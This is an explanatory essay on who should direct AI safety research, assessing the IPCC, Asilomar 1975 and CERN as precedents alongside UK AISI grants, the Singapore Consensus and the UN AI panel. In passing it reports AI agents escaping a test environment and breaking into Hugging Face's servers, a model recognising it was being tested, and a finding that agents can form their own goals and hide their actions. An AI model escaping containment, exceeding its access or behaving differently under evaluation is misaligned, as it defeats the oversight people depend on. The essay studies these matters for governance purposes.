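# The IPCC, Asilomar and CERN as models for directing AI safety science

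## What it means to direct AI safety science

AI safety science is research on how AI systems can cause harm, how to measure that risk and how to reduce it. There are reasons for either scientists or governments to set its priorities. Scientists know which problems are ready to be studied, while governments answer to the public that would bear the harm. Companies limit what either group can direct, because they employ many of the researchers and own the frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They also own much of the compute (chips and data centres) needed to study those models.

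Three precedents often come up in arguments over the question, and each has advocates who want something like it for AI. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reviews climate research, and governments approve its summaries. At Asilomar, a conference centre in California, biologists agreed in 1975 on safety rules for their own experiments with recombinant DNA. CERN is a physics laboratory near Geneva that its member states fund and govern together.

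Directing research means deciding which questions researchers study, who pays, who does the work, and who approves the final findings or rules. No single body has to make all four decisions, and none did in the three precedents.

| Precedent | Questions | Money | Work | Sign-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Governments agree the outline of each report | Governments; authors' employers cover most of their time | Volunteer scientists, who review existing research | Governments, with the authors present |
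| Asilomar 1975 | The biologists who organised the meeting | Public research funders | Biologists in their own laboratories | The participants, then US funding authorities |
| CERN | Physicists propose, member states approve the programme | Member states | CERN staff and visiting university teams | Member states for plans and budgets, physicists for results |

Scientists do the work in every row of the table and public money pays for most of it, so the choice between scientists and governments is less stark than it sounds in the opening question. The rows differ most in who signs off on the work. The IPCC does no new experiments, and its governments decide what a report should cover, which is different from telling laboratories what to try next. Companies make none of the decisions in the table, whereas they make several in AI.

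### Who makes the decisions now

Inside a frontier company, management can make all four. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, hires its own safety researchers, pays them, and sets the rules on what they may share with outsiders. There is a good case for such teams, although their researchers work as employees under management's direction. Chatham House, the London policy institute, conceded in its assessment of a "CERN for AI" that the best safety research may happen alongside cutting-edge development, where researchers understand the systems and can watch for risks firsthand.

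OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026 showed what directing AI safety science can mean. On 2 October, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) relayed reports that some material may have gone to an outside AI safety organisation. A week later, OpenAI said an investigation had found that Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni had breached its policies on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak replied that the company had cited the way he communicated with METR, an independent non-profit evaluator, even though talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

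Nobody outside can settle that dispute without seeing what the three shared, but some facts are undisputed. OpenAI itself brought in METR after a swarm of the company's AI agents escaped a testing ground in July and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI development. METR published a detailed report in late August. OpenAI invited this outside scrutiny, but it also controlled which of its staff could speak to the investigators and on what terms. In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three urged the company to keep its promise to let in third-party monitors, who had to rely on that promise for access.

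Governments direct part of the field by paying for it. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, has more than 100 technical staff and says it has priority access to top models. It also funds outside researchers through its Alignment Project, launched in July 2025, which supports work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The institute chose the project's two main questions, which UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* lists as how to prevent AI systems from taking actions that endanger collective security even when they try to, and how to design systems that do not try. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*, the institute deliberately picked areas that it thinks the AI safety community underrates.

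According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101, worked with those applicants on their plans and budgets, and then sent the full proposals to expert reviewers and a moderation board. Sixty won grants. One went to a group led by the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who are applying the economics of rules and incentives to the control of AI, which a company safety team might never have commissioned. The institute steers smaller grants in much the same way. For the Challenge Fund, worth up to £200,000 a project, it sets priority areas and assigns shortlisted applicants a member of staff to help them revise their proposals, according to UK AISI's *Grants*.

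The Alignment Project's funding is less purely public than the institute's position suggests. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the £27 million, about a fifth, and Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic are also backers. OpenAI said its contribution would not influence which projects were chosen, according to the aggregator Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*. The selection steps that the institute describes also give funders no vote, so the separation of funding from the choice of research is reasonable.

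The programme is weaker on continuity. In February 2026 the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* promised a second round for the summer. The programme's web page, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, now carries a notice that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although the institute expects to run other academic grants. That change would matter to a university group deciding whether to move into alignment for five years.

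A newer British project relies more on the companies. In October 2026 the government committed £100 million to an AI biosecurity laboratory, and OpenAI and Anthropic contributed up to £200 million in credits and model access, but no cash (Stan, 2026, *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic*). Because the laboratory can't use credits to pay salaries or buy a rival's product, a company that contributes them keeps some say over how the laboratory works, even if it has no seat on any committee.

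Scientists write research agendas. The best-known attempt at a common one is *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025). A planning committee of eight, all from universities and research institutes, prepared a consultation draft. It drew on the International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment of advanced AI's risks chaired by Yoshua Bengio, and on existing agendas from companies, academics and government bodies. More than 100 people from 11 countries discussed the draft at a meeting in Singapore on 26 April 2025, and the organisers revised it over several rounds of written and spoken comment. The participants included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several government institutes, all contributing in a personal capacity.

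The result sorts technical research into assessing risk, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling systems after release. It leaves out policy research. Its most useful idea about who directs research is the "area of mutual interest", meaning research that competitors lose little by sharing. Song and colleagues draw an analogy with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but collaborate on aviation safety information. Their candidates in AI include risk thresholds and verification methods. The idea explains why rival companies might accept a common agenda. Their acceptance would be limited, though, because each company judges for itself what is too sensitive to share. The OpenAI dispute was over such a judgement.

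An agenda like this settles none of the other three decisions. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) updated the list in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* after a second meeting in May 2026. They hope it will inform research funding but describe it as "not a policy document". They also acknowledge that better research has limits, since existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents and developers need stronger incentives to use them. The update was also less purely academic, as its steering committee included an official of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and a representative of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

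These groups overlap a good deal. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, sat on both Singapore committees, and founded LawZero, a non-profit that won one of the Alignment Project's grants. The field is so small that whether "scientists" or "governments" are put in charge, the same few dozen people may make the decisions, only in different roles.

The companies' control over the models is also limited. Anyone can download an open-weight model and study it without permission, and Bengio and colleagues estimate that such models are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier. On cyber capabilities, UK AISI found that recent open models performed about as well as closed ones released 4 to 7 months earlier. Outsiders can therefore do a lot of safety research on systems not far behind the best, but they cannot study the newest closed models or the systems a company runs only internally this way.

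Sign-off is the least settled of the four decisions. Bengio and colleagues call the auditing of AI systems a developing but immature field. They cite a case in which Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested Anthropic's Claude 4.6 and found that the model often verbalized its awareness of being tested. Apollo concluded that its evaluations could not provide reliable evidence of the model's actual alignment. Giving the sign-off to a different body would not by itself have solved this measurement problem.

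### How an argument from precedent works

Someone who calls for "an IPCC for AI" is making an argument with several steps. An institution dealt well with a hard problem; it did so because of certain features; AI presents a similar problem and has the same features; so an institution of that kind would work for AI. Any of the steps can fail, which gives three tests to put to each precedent:

1. Did the precedent do what people claim for it?
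2. Which features made it work?
3. Does AI have those features?

Nuclear history, the most heavily used source of comparisons for AI, supplies examples of all three. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from it. According to Hatz, Toby Ord found that Soviet spying had undermined the Manhattan Project's security. He concluded that even with wartime secrecy, rival AI teams would stay close behind, leaving little time for late work on safety. The precedent therefore does not support the claim that a similar secret AI project could keep its lead long enough to solve safety at the end.

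Identifying the features that mattered is harder, because a successful institution has many and its admirers tend to notice the visible ones. Comparing a success with a failure helps. The Baruch Plan, which the United States proposed to the United Nations after the Second World War, would have handed dangerous nuclear activities to an international body. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose 2025 study Hatz discusses, attribute its failure to the Soviet view that it would lock in American dominance. They argue that the later Non-Proliferation Treaty fared better because by then the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained from stopping the spread of weapons. If that is right, the treaty succeeded because of a shared interest, which copying its clauses or inspectors would not reproduce.

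Boudreaux and colleagues then ask whether AI has that feature. They think a similar agreement is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of what stability in AI would mean. Other critics in Hatz's review list more differences from nuclear weapons, which are a narrow class of military technology: AI has uses across the economy, it is digital and hard to detect, private actors do much of the research, and experts disagree about the risks. A difference counts against a precedent only if it affects something that made the precedent work, so a comparison has to start by identifying those features.

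Comparisons that fit badly can still persuade, partly because they have other uses. Hatz finds that writers use the nuclear analogy to borrow concepts, to draw warnings from failures, and to widen the range of proposals that people will discuss, and that none of these uses depends on close similarity. A large and strange proposal sounds more reasonable when people hear that governments once seriously considered or built something like it, even if the resemblance is superficial. People can also apply labels loosely. For example, Hatz lists a plan modelled on CERN among the borrowings from nuclear governance, although CERN does particle physics and has never had a role in controlling weapons.

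Hatz offers this as a defence of the analogy against its critics, and it is a convincing defence of using analogies to think. It is much less helpful to people who want to copy an institution. As Hatz accepts, direct policy transfer requires close similarity, and "build a CERN for AI" appears to call for such a transfer. Advocates can fairly reply that the name is only shorthand for a big public laboratory, but then CERN's record is no longer evidence that the laboratory would succeed.

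*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) works in the other direction, from the job to the institution. It begins with eight functions that international bodies might perform, among them supporting safety research, building consensus on risks and monitoring compliance. It then groups these into four possible institutions and gives precedents for each. The IPCC is a precedent for a commission that would establish a scientific position on advanced AI, and CERN is one for an "AI Safety Project" that would give leading researchers compute and access to advanced models. Asilomar is not among the precedents, perhaps because it was a meeting and left no standing body.

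Starting from functions makes it harder to pick an institution for its reputation, but the match between function and institution still has to pass the same tests. Ho and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, expect the commission to face politicisation and limited research on advanced AI. They warn that the safety project might not get adequate access to models and might draw safety researchers away from the companies where they are most useful.

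## The IPCC: scientific assessment approved by governments

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the IPCC in 1988 to give political leaders regular scientific assessments of climate change. According to the IPCC, it has 195 member states and publishes a full set of reports every five to seven years. The last set informed the first global stocktake in 2023, the formal review of countries' collective progress under the Paris Agreement.

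The IPCC does not run climate models or take measurements of its own (IPCC factsheet, 2024). It can therefore steer new research only by identifying gaps in knowledge, and other bodies decide whether to fund work to fill them.

### From outline to approval

Under the procedures of the IPCC (2013), a report begins with a scoping meeting, where experts draft an outline. The Bureau, the IPCC's elected leadership, chooses these experts from people nominated by governments, observer organisations and the Bureau itself. The member governments then decide whether the IPCC will prepare the report, and agree on its scope, outline, schedule and budget.

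The same groups draw up lists of possible authors. The Bureau selects from these lists and can add experts whose publications it knows. It has to balance scientific views, regions and gender, and to mix newcomers with experienced authors. Governments therefore have a lot of influence over the pool of candidates, but no single government can put its own scientist on a chapter.

The authors write a first draft, and outside experts normally get eight weeks to review it. Experts and governments then have at least eight weeks to review a second draft and a first draft of the summary for policymakers. As the IPCC's *Preparing Reports* describes, each chapter has two or more review editors, who make sure that the authors take every comment into account, and the IPCC eventually publishes all the comments and replies. Governments then submit written comments on the final draft of the summary.

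In the last step, government delegates meet to approve the summary and must agree on every sentence, with authors in the room. The authors decide whether an amendment is scientifically correct, according to the Climate Service Center's *IPCC AR6 made easy*. The long report behind the summary needs only what the IPCC (2024), in a second factsheet, calls "acceptance", which means governments agree that it is comprehensive, objective and balanced without debating its wording. After that, authors can make substantive changes to the chapters only to keep them consistent with the approved summary.

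People who have run this process think approval is worth the trouble. *Governmental approval*, a scholarly chapter on the procedure, quotes Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's chair, telling governments in 2009 that they had "full ownership" of the report because they had approved it. Two former Bureau members, Chris Field and Vicente Barros, credit this shared ownership with much of the reports' influence. They are not neutral, but the reasoning is plausible, since a government that has agreed to a sentence will find it awkward to dispute it in a negotiation.

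Because governments approve IPCC summaries by consensus, one determined government can keep out a true statement, though authors can refuse a false one. When governments approved the 2023 synthesis summary, Finland tried to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change, but Saudi Arabia objected and the line was left out, according to the journalist Ajit Niranjan, quoted in EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*.

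Governments must also agree on the timetable by consensus, and this requirement has nearly stopped the IPCC's work. In October 2026, in Addis Ababa, they failed for the sixth meeting in a row to agree when to publish the next three reports, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). Many governments want all three published before the second stocktake ends in late 2028. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia are among the most vocal in calling for some to be published later. Bomzan (2026) explains in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* that supporters of a slower pace object to squeezing the work into less than three years to meet a political deadline.

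The governments met again online in December. They agreed a budget for 2027 but put off a decision on the timetable until March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). IPCC chair Jim Skea had said in April that publishing by the end of 2028 would require a decision before the end of 2026, so by his reckoning the reports will miss the stocktake.

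The United States has stopped taking part in the IPCC. On 7 January 2026 President Trump directed US agencies to withdraw as soon as possible, in a memorandum published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026). The IPCC replied that participation is voluntary and open to every member of the UN or the World Meteorological Organization, "with or without a formal announcement". The US delegation did not attend the March session in Bangkok, where the remaining governments faced a budget shortfall, according to Bloomberg Government's *Major United Nations Report Faces Budget Woes Amid US Pull Back* (2026). By the IPCC's account of its rules, a later administration could return just by sending a delegation.

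### Proposals for an IPCC for AI

The best-known proposal came in October 2023, just before the UK's AI Safety Summit. In *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC*, Suleyman (2023) and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt called for an International Panel on AI Safety. Eight days later, they and five co-authors, including Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published design principles for it in *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023). The panel would regularly evaluate what AI systems can do, how fast they are improving and what risks they pose.

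Suleyman and Schmidt were attracted to the IPCC because it reviews existing research without doing its own or recommending policy. They thought these limits would keep an AI panel cheap and free of conflicts of interest. They wanted computer scientists to lead the panel "rather than political appointees or diplomats". Their design keeps the IPCC's assessment work but drops approval by governments, which the IPCC's own leaders credit for its influence. The fuller proposal also goes beyond reviewing existing research. Where agreed measures of AI progress do not exist, the panel "would help produce them", which amounts to research in a field with measurement problems as basic as AI's.

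Two members of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, rejected the whole idea in *Ex Google CEO’s Call for UN Organization Focused on Artificial Intelligence*. James Broughel argued that the IPCC overstates risks, plays down uncertainty and pushes scientists towards an artificial consensus. Jessica Melugin argued that global regulation rarely achieves its goals. Her objection does not apply to this proposal, which excludes regulatory powers.

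Broughel's criticism is harder to dismiss, though critics have also accused the IPCC of the opposite bias, making overly optimistic predictions for the sake of political compromise. The IPCC's rules also require authors to set out competing views that have significant scientific support. But a short summary that everyone has to agree on leaves little room for those views, and the loss would be greater in AI than in climate science because AI experts disagree about basic questions.

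Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks*, concluded that no one body could do everything that people wanted from an IPCC for AI. Broad membership wins political support but slows the work down. A wide scope appeals to countries that care more about AI's benefits, but it gives everyone more to argue over. They therefore recommended two reports:

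- The UN would run a slow assessment on the IPCC model, with governments deeply involved, over a cycle of several years and across a wide range of AI issues.
- A separate body would publish an annual report on the risks of advanced AI, with independent scientists in charge.

They also warned against a scientist-led process under the UN, which could weaken the content on risk without gaining the legitimacy that comes from involving every government.

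A third design is meant to keep governments involved without giving each a veto. In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) proposed a council of 40 member states above a committee of 15 to 20 experts with no current ties to industry or government. The experts' text would stand unless two-thirds of the council voted to change it. A state that disagreed could add a footnote saying so. The council would aim to approve the final report by consensus, but a two-thirds vote would be enough.

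If all 40 states vote, a two-thirds majority is 27 votes. If the experts' draft had named fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change, Saudi Arabia would have needed 26 allies to remove the line, whereas in the IPCC it needs none. The rule protects what the experts have already written, but it would have done little for Finland, which was trying to add something and would have needed 27 votes itself. Morse and colleagues accept that their system departs from the IPCC's, but argue that an annual report leaves too little time to reach unanimity. They also want the leading AI countries on the council, because a report without them would lack credibility, but those countries could still leave if they were outvoted.

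### What governments built

Governments have created two assessments of AI, and neither has line-by-line approval.

| | Who chooses the experts | Who approves the text | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | The elected Bureau, mostly from lists that governments and observers supply | Governments, line by line for the summary | Five to seven years |
| International AI Safety Report (2024 rules) | The UK commissioned it under Bengio; countries sent representatives to an advisory panel | The chair | One-year initial mandate |
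| UN Scientific Panel | The Secretary-General recommends, the General Assembly appoints | The panel itself | Annual, with briefs in between |

The UK government commissioned the International AI Safety Report at the 2023 summit, with the backing of 28 countries and the European Union. According to Pouget and colleagues, the UK alone set the procedures for the 2024 interim edition and gave Bengio full editorial control. Representatives of 30 countries, the EU and the UN could comment on drafts and record dissent, but not block anything. Ireland's representative objected that the tone was "excessively negative", and the objection was published, whereas Broughel expects an international panel to bury such disagreement. Because governments could not block the report, it was produced quickly, but none of them was committed to its findings.

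The UN's version began with the Global Digital Compact, which member states adopted in 2024. On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Scientific Panel) through resolution 79/325. An EU speaker welcomed the consensus behind the resolution, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

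The consensus ended on 12 February 2026, when the United States asked for a recorded vote on the 40 people the Secretary-General had recommended. The Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The US representative called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine supported the panel but objected to Russia's nominee, citing that person's links to Russian state institutions. Governments argued over the appointments because these were their main remaining opportunity to influence the panel.

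The members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and the UN neither reviews nor approves their findings. Pouget and colleagues had warned against a similar arrangement, a scientist-led panel inside the UN with a broad remit and no government approval. They feared that a broad remit would dilute the material on risk, but this has not happened so far. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, published on 1 July 2026, covers seven areas, including education, the economy and human rights, but its central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities.

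### How well the model fits AI

United Nations University's *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (2025) notes that people often compare the UN Scientific Panel with the IPCC. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, a former UN negotiator on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues that such bodies need both legitimacy and independence, but that strengthening one tends to weaken the other. Too much government involvement makes the science less credible, and too little leads governments to ignore it. The IPCC balances the two by giving governments and experts separate spaces and setting detailed rules for how they interact. The UN Scientific Panel started with much less of this structure because governments could not agree on its working principles and adopted a vague resolution.

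During the negotiations, developing countries wanted governments to have a light guiding role and more say in nominations, while richer countries firmly opposed any way for governments to influence the panel. Nearly everyone agreed on keeping technology companies at a distance, but Oweke counts four panel members whose main jobs are at large US technology firms.

The US withdrawal from the IPCC suggests that government approval does not reliably give an assessment legitimacy. The United States could contest every sentence of an IPCC summary, but it still left within weeks of voting against the UN Scientific Panel, where it had no such power. The country that is home to most of the leading AI companies has thus rejected both designs, and a different approval procedure probably would not have changed its mind. Approval may still matter to other members, but they have less to gain from approving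 the UN Scientific Panel's text. The IPCC's summaries feed into negotiations under a climate treaty, where agreed wording is useful, whereas the UN Scientific Panel reports to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which is a forum for discussion.

Speed is a more serious difficulty. The evaluator METR measures progress by "time horizon", the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons on its largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate:

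- one year holds 12 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 3.3 doublings, or roughly a tenfold increase;
- a six-year IPCC cycle holds 72 ÷ 3.6 = 20 doublings, or roughly a millionfold increase.

The second figure illustrates how badly the two timetables match and is not a forecast. METR puts the time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours, and a million times that is around 14,000 years of full-time work, too long for the measure to mean much. If scientists began an AI assessment on the IPCC's schedule, few people would still be using the systems it described by the time governments approved the summary. Even the UN Scientific Panel's next report, due for the Dialogue in May 2027, will come almost three doublings after the first.

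The panel addresses this by publishing short briefs between reports. The first appeared on 21 September 2026, about two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while under evaluation. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio, now one of the panel's two chairs, said that three conditions for losing control had come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel found that someone had neglected basic cybersecurity, but it was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but said that stopping this incident gives no assurance about more capable systems.

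No IPCC report could have appeared that quickly, because the two main rounds of review normally take at least 16 weeks in total, longer than the time between the breach and the brief. The panel saved time partly by checking less. It released an "advance unedited version", and Oweke notes that briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. Less checking seems a reasonable trade for speed in an account of a recent event, provided that a slower report later returns to the same evidence.

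Faster publication does not help with evidence that nobody outside a company has seen. Climate scientists work mostly from published research, and the IPCC's rules allow unpublished material if reviewers have access to it. AI companies have commercial reasons to withhold much of the best information about their models. The 2024 interim edition of the International AI Safety Report relied on published sources and had no way to include proprietary or classified data.

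Each proposal has a partial remedy. Suleyman and colleagues would have protected intellectual property so that companies felt comfortable sharing detailed information. Morse and colleagues would have given industry an advisory council and let a few experts with company ties into the working groups. Both remedies depend on companies choosing to share, and a panel that needs their goodwill has a reason to be careful about what it writes. The Hugging Face case does not remove this doubt, because METR's report, which OpenAI had invited, was already public by the time of the brief. If OpenAI had kept the incident to itself and Hugging Face had not noticed it, a panel that synthesises existing research would have had no material on it.

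Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects to the July report's definition of AI, which mentions neither objectives nor the people who set them. The panel writes of systems that "perceive, learn and act", whereas the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, defined AI systems in 2019 as pursuing "human-defined objectives". Salvaggio fears that policies built on the report will repeat this omission, which he attributes partly to Bengio's concern with AI that behaves in ways its designers did not expect.

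The omission is real, but Bengio's influence cannot fully explain it. Salvaggio notes that the OECD dropped "human-defined" in 2023 and the EU left it out of its AI Act in 2024, both before the panel existed. Governments negotiated both texts, so there is little reason to think that line-by-line government approval would have restored the reference to developers. Salvaggio also acknowledges that, elsewhere in the report, the panel attributes harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment.

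## Asilomar 1975: scientists setting their own rules

The biologists who met at Asilomar in February 1975, unlike the scientists who write IPCC reports, set limits on experiments they themselves wanted to do, before any government ordered them to.

The scientists at Asilomar were setting rules for recombinant DNA, which is made by joining DNA from different organisms. In June 1971, Robert Pollack of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory called Paul Berg at Stanford to ask why he planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus, into the bacterium *E. coli*. The virus could cause uncontrolled growth in hamster cells, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) reports that Berg dismissed the worry at first, then talked it over with colleagues and dropped the experiment a few months later.

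By the summer of 1973, Herbert Boyer, Stanley Cohen and others had found a much easier way to join DNA from any two organisms, so many laboratories could soon do what Berg had decided against. Scientists at a conference that summer voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to examine the hazards, and the Academy asked Berg to help.

### The 1974 letter and the moratorium

Berg's committee published its answer as a letter in *Science* on 26 July 1974. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists throughout the world to join them in putting off two types of experiment:

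- giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics, or a new ability to make toxins;
- joining DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria.

They asked only for caution about putting other animal DNA into bacteria. They acknowledged that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", because there were few data. They also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, to consider setting up a committee to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting in early 1975.

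Nobody enforced this moratorium, and some scientists protested against it, but everyone observed it for the seven months until the meeting, according to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety non-profit. Grace also reports that the signers limited the list of experiments partly to make it easier for others to accept.

### The meeting

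The conference ran from 24 to 27 February 1975. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, counts 155 participants, of whom 83 came from US institutions, 51 from institutions abroad and 21 from the news media. The National Science Foundation and the National Cancer Institute, which is part of NIH, paid for the conference. The organisers invited scientists who were doing or planning the research, experts on its hazards, and people the session chairs had picked. Cobb thinks Berg largely chose the delegates himself.

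The organisers also kept biological warfare and the genetic engineering of humans off the agenda. David Baltimore, one of the five, ruled out biological warfare when he opened the meeting, even though he thought recombinant DNA was possibly the most potent technology for it. A working group wanted the conference to call for a treaty against military uses, but the organisers left that out of the statement they put to the vote. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, had nobody in the room, and one of its members said that a lone left-winger among 150 people would have been "a set-up". The group sent an open letter demanding public participation.

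On the last night a law professor, Roger Dworkin, told the scientists what might happen to them and their institutions if the research hurt someone. By Grace's account, the talk scared them into producing recommendations the next day. The organisers had hoped to avoid a vote because they did not expect agreement, but the participants insisted on voting. A large majority backed the organisers' draft, although James Watson and Cohen, who had both signed the 1974 letter, voted against it. The organisers then edited the text again, which annoyed some who had voted for it.

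The final text, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, let most of the research go ahead under the main rule that the effectiveness of containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. It defined four levels of containment.

| Level | Experiments | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Hazards are well understood and small | Laboratory coats; no eating, drinking or smoking |
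| Low | New organisms that are unlikely to be more harmful than the old ones | Restricted access; safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols |
| Moderate | The result could plausibly cause disease or ecological damage | Gloves; negative air pressure; weakened bacteria |
| High | The damage could be severe | Air locks; showers on leaving; treated waste; rigorously tested weakened bacteria |

Experiments with monkey DNA, for example, required a moderate-risk laboratory and bacteria that could barely multiply outside it. Experiments with DNA from most cold-blooded animals needed only a low-risk laboratory and the safest bacteria available. The participants ruled out a few experiments for the time being, such as copying toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. They planned to start with strict rules and expected to relax them as evidence came in.

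Scientists at the meeting realised that they could breed weakened bacteria unable to survive in the wild, so that safety would not depend on technicians never making a mistake. This gave people who disagreed about the danger something practical to agree on.

### How the rules became binding

The recommendations went to an NIH committee under the agency's director, Donald Fredrickson, and NIH issued guidelines in the summer of 1976. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the guidelines assigned each type of experiment a physical containment level from P1 to P4 and a biological containment level from EK1 to EK3. At EK2, on average only one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. At EK3, scientists had to confirm the safety of such bacteria by feeding them to animals.

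Congress never passed a law on recombinant DNA research, but NIH paid for the vast majority of it in the United States and could withhold support from anyone who ignored the guidelines. Scientists had decided on the pause and drafted the rules, but a government agency turned those rules into conditions of funding that a university laboratory could hardly refuse.

Private companies took no NIH grants, so the guidelines did not bind them. Grace found that they still followed the rules more rigorously than most universities did, because they had strong incentives to comply and more money to spend on safety. Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, shows that companies around Boston were also subject to local law. In the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, imposed a three-month moratorium of its own. It then appointed a review board that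 included clerical workers, physicians and neighbourhood leaders, and the board went beyond NIH's requirements.

City rules applied to companies as well as universities. In 1982 the biotechnology firm Biogen was negotiating with Cambridge to grow engineered bacteria at 100 times the permitted scale when a technician poured five gallons of them down a sink. The firm's president had to sample water from the sewers and answer questions from city officials. About ninety communities in the Boston area had rules by 2024, and Scheffler argues that companies came to like them because clear rules made it safer to invest in a laboratory. Corporate good behaviour was therefore only partly voluntary, at least where the industry became most concentrated.

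### Was it a success?

The moratorium held, the participants agreed on rules, and NIH adopted them. It is much harder to say whether this made people safer, because the dangers turned out to be almost non-existent. Grace concludes that the precautions would probably have helped if the risk had been real, but that nobody knows by how much. The weakened bacteria proved hardier than their designers had believed.

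It is also unclear whether the scientists would have stopped for long if the evidence had looked worse. Berg, Watson and Maxine Singer, another organiser, all noticed that researchers tended to consider their own experiments safe while agreeing that other people's might not be. Some participants thought science should never be constrained. Asilomar shows that scientists can accept a short delay and some inconvenience, but many people who cite it as a precedent for AI need it to show more than that.

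According to *Distillations*, the magazine of the Science History Institute, Berg told an interviewer in March 1977 that the moratorium had been right at the time but that he did not know what he would say if he had to do it over again. He later credited the meeting's success to its narrow focus on scientific questions and to the journalists, whose presence kept it from looking secretive. *Trust in Science* quotes him as writing that the scientists had "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology".

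In *Getting democracy wrong*, Blue and Hogan (2024) argue that the Asilomar approach lets the people who develop a technology define its risks, and leaves the public to defer to them. Many of the original organisers also came to doubt the approach. At a follow-up meeting in 2000, attendees agreed that it no longer suited biotechnology, because opinion had polarised and commercial interests had undermined scientists' claim to govern themselves.

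The Cambridge review board is good evidence for Blue and Hogan's side. Ordinary residents handled a technical question competently and let the research continue, and the area later became the world's densest cluster of biotechnology companies. But the board began work two years after Berg's letter. A small group of experts could act quickly because it consulted so few people, and a public process would probably have started after the experiments had begun.

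Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that Asilomar's legacy is its approach to self-regulation, not its specific rules. That seems to understate the rules' importance. According to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*, they influenced the biosafety levels that laboratories worldwide still use. When scientists returned to Asilomar in 2025 for the fiftieth anniversary, their three-day summit produced no single formal statement.

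### From Asilomar to AI

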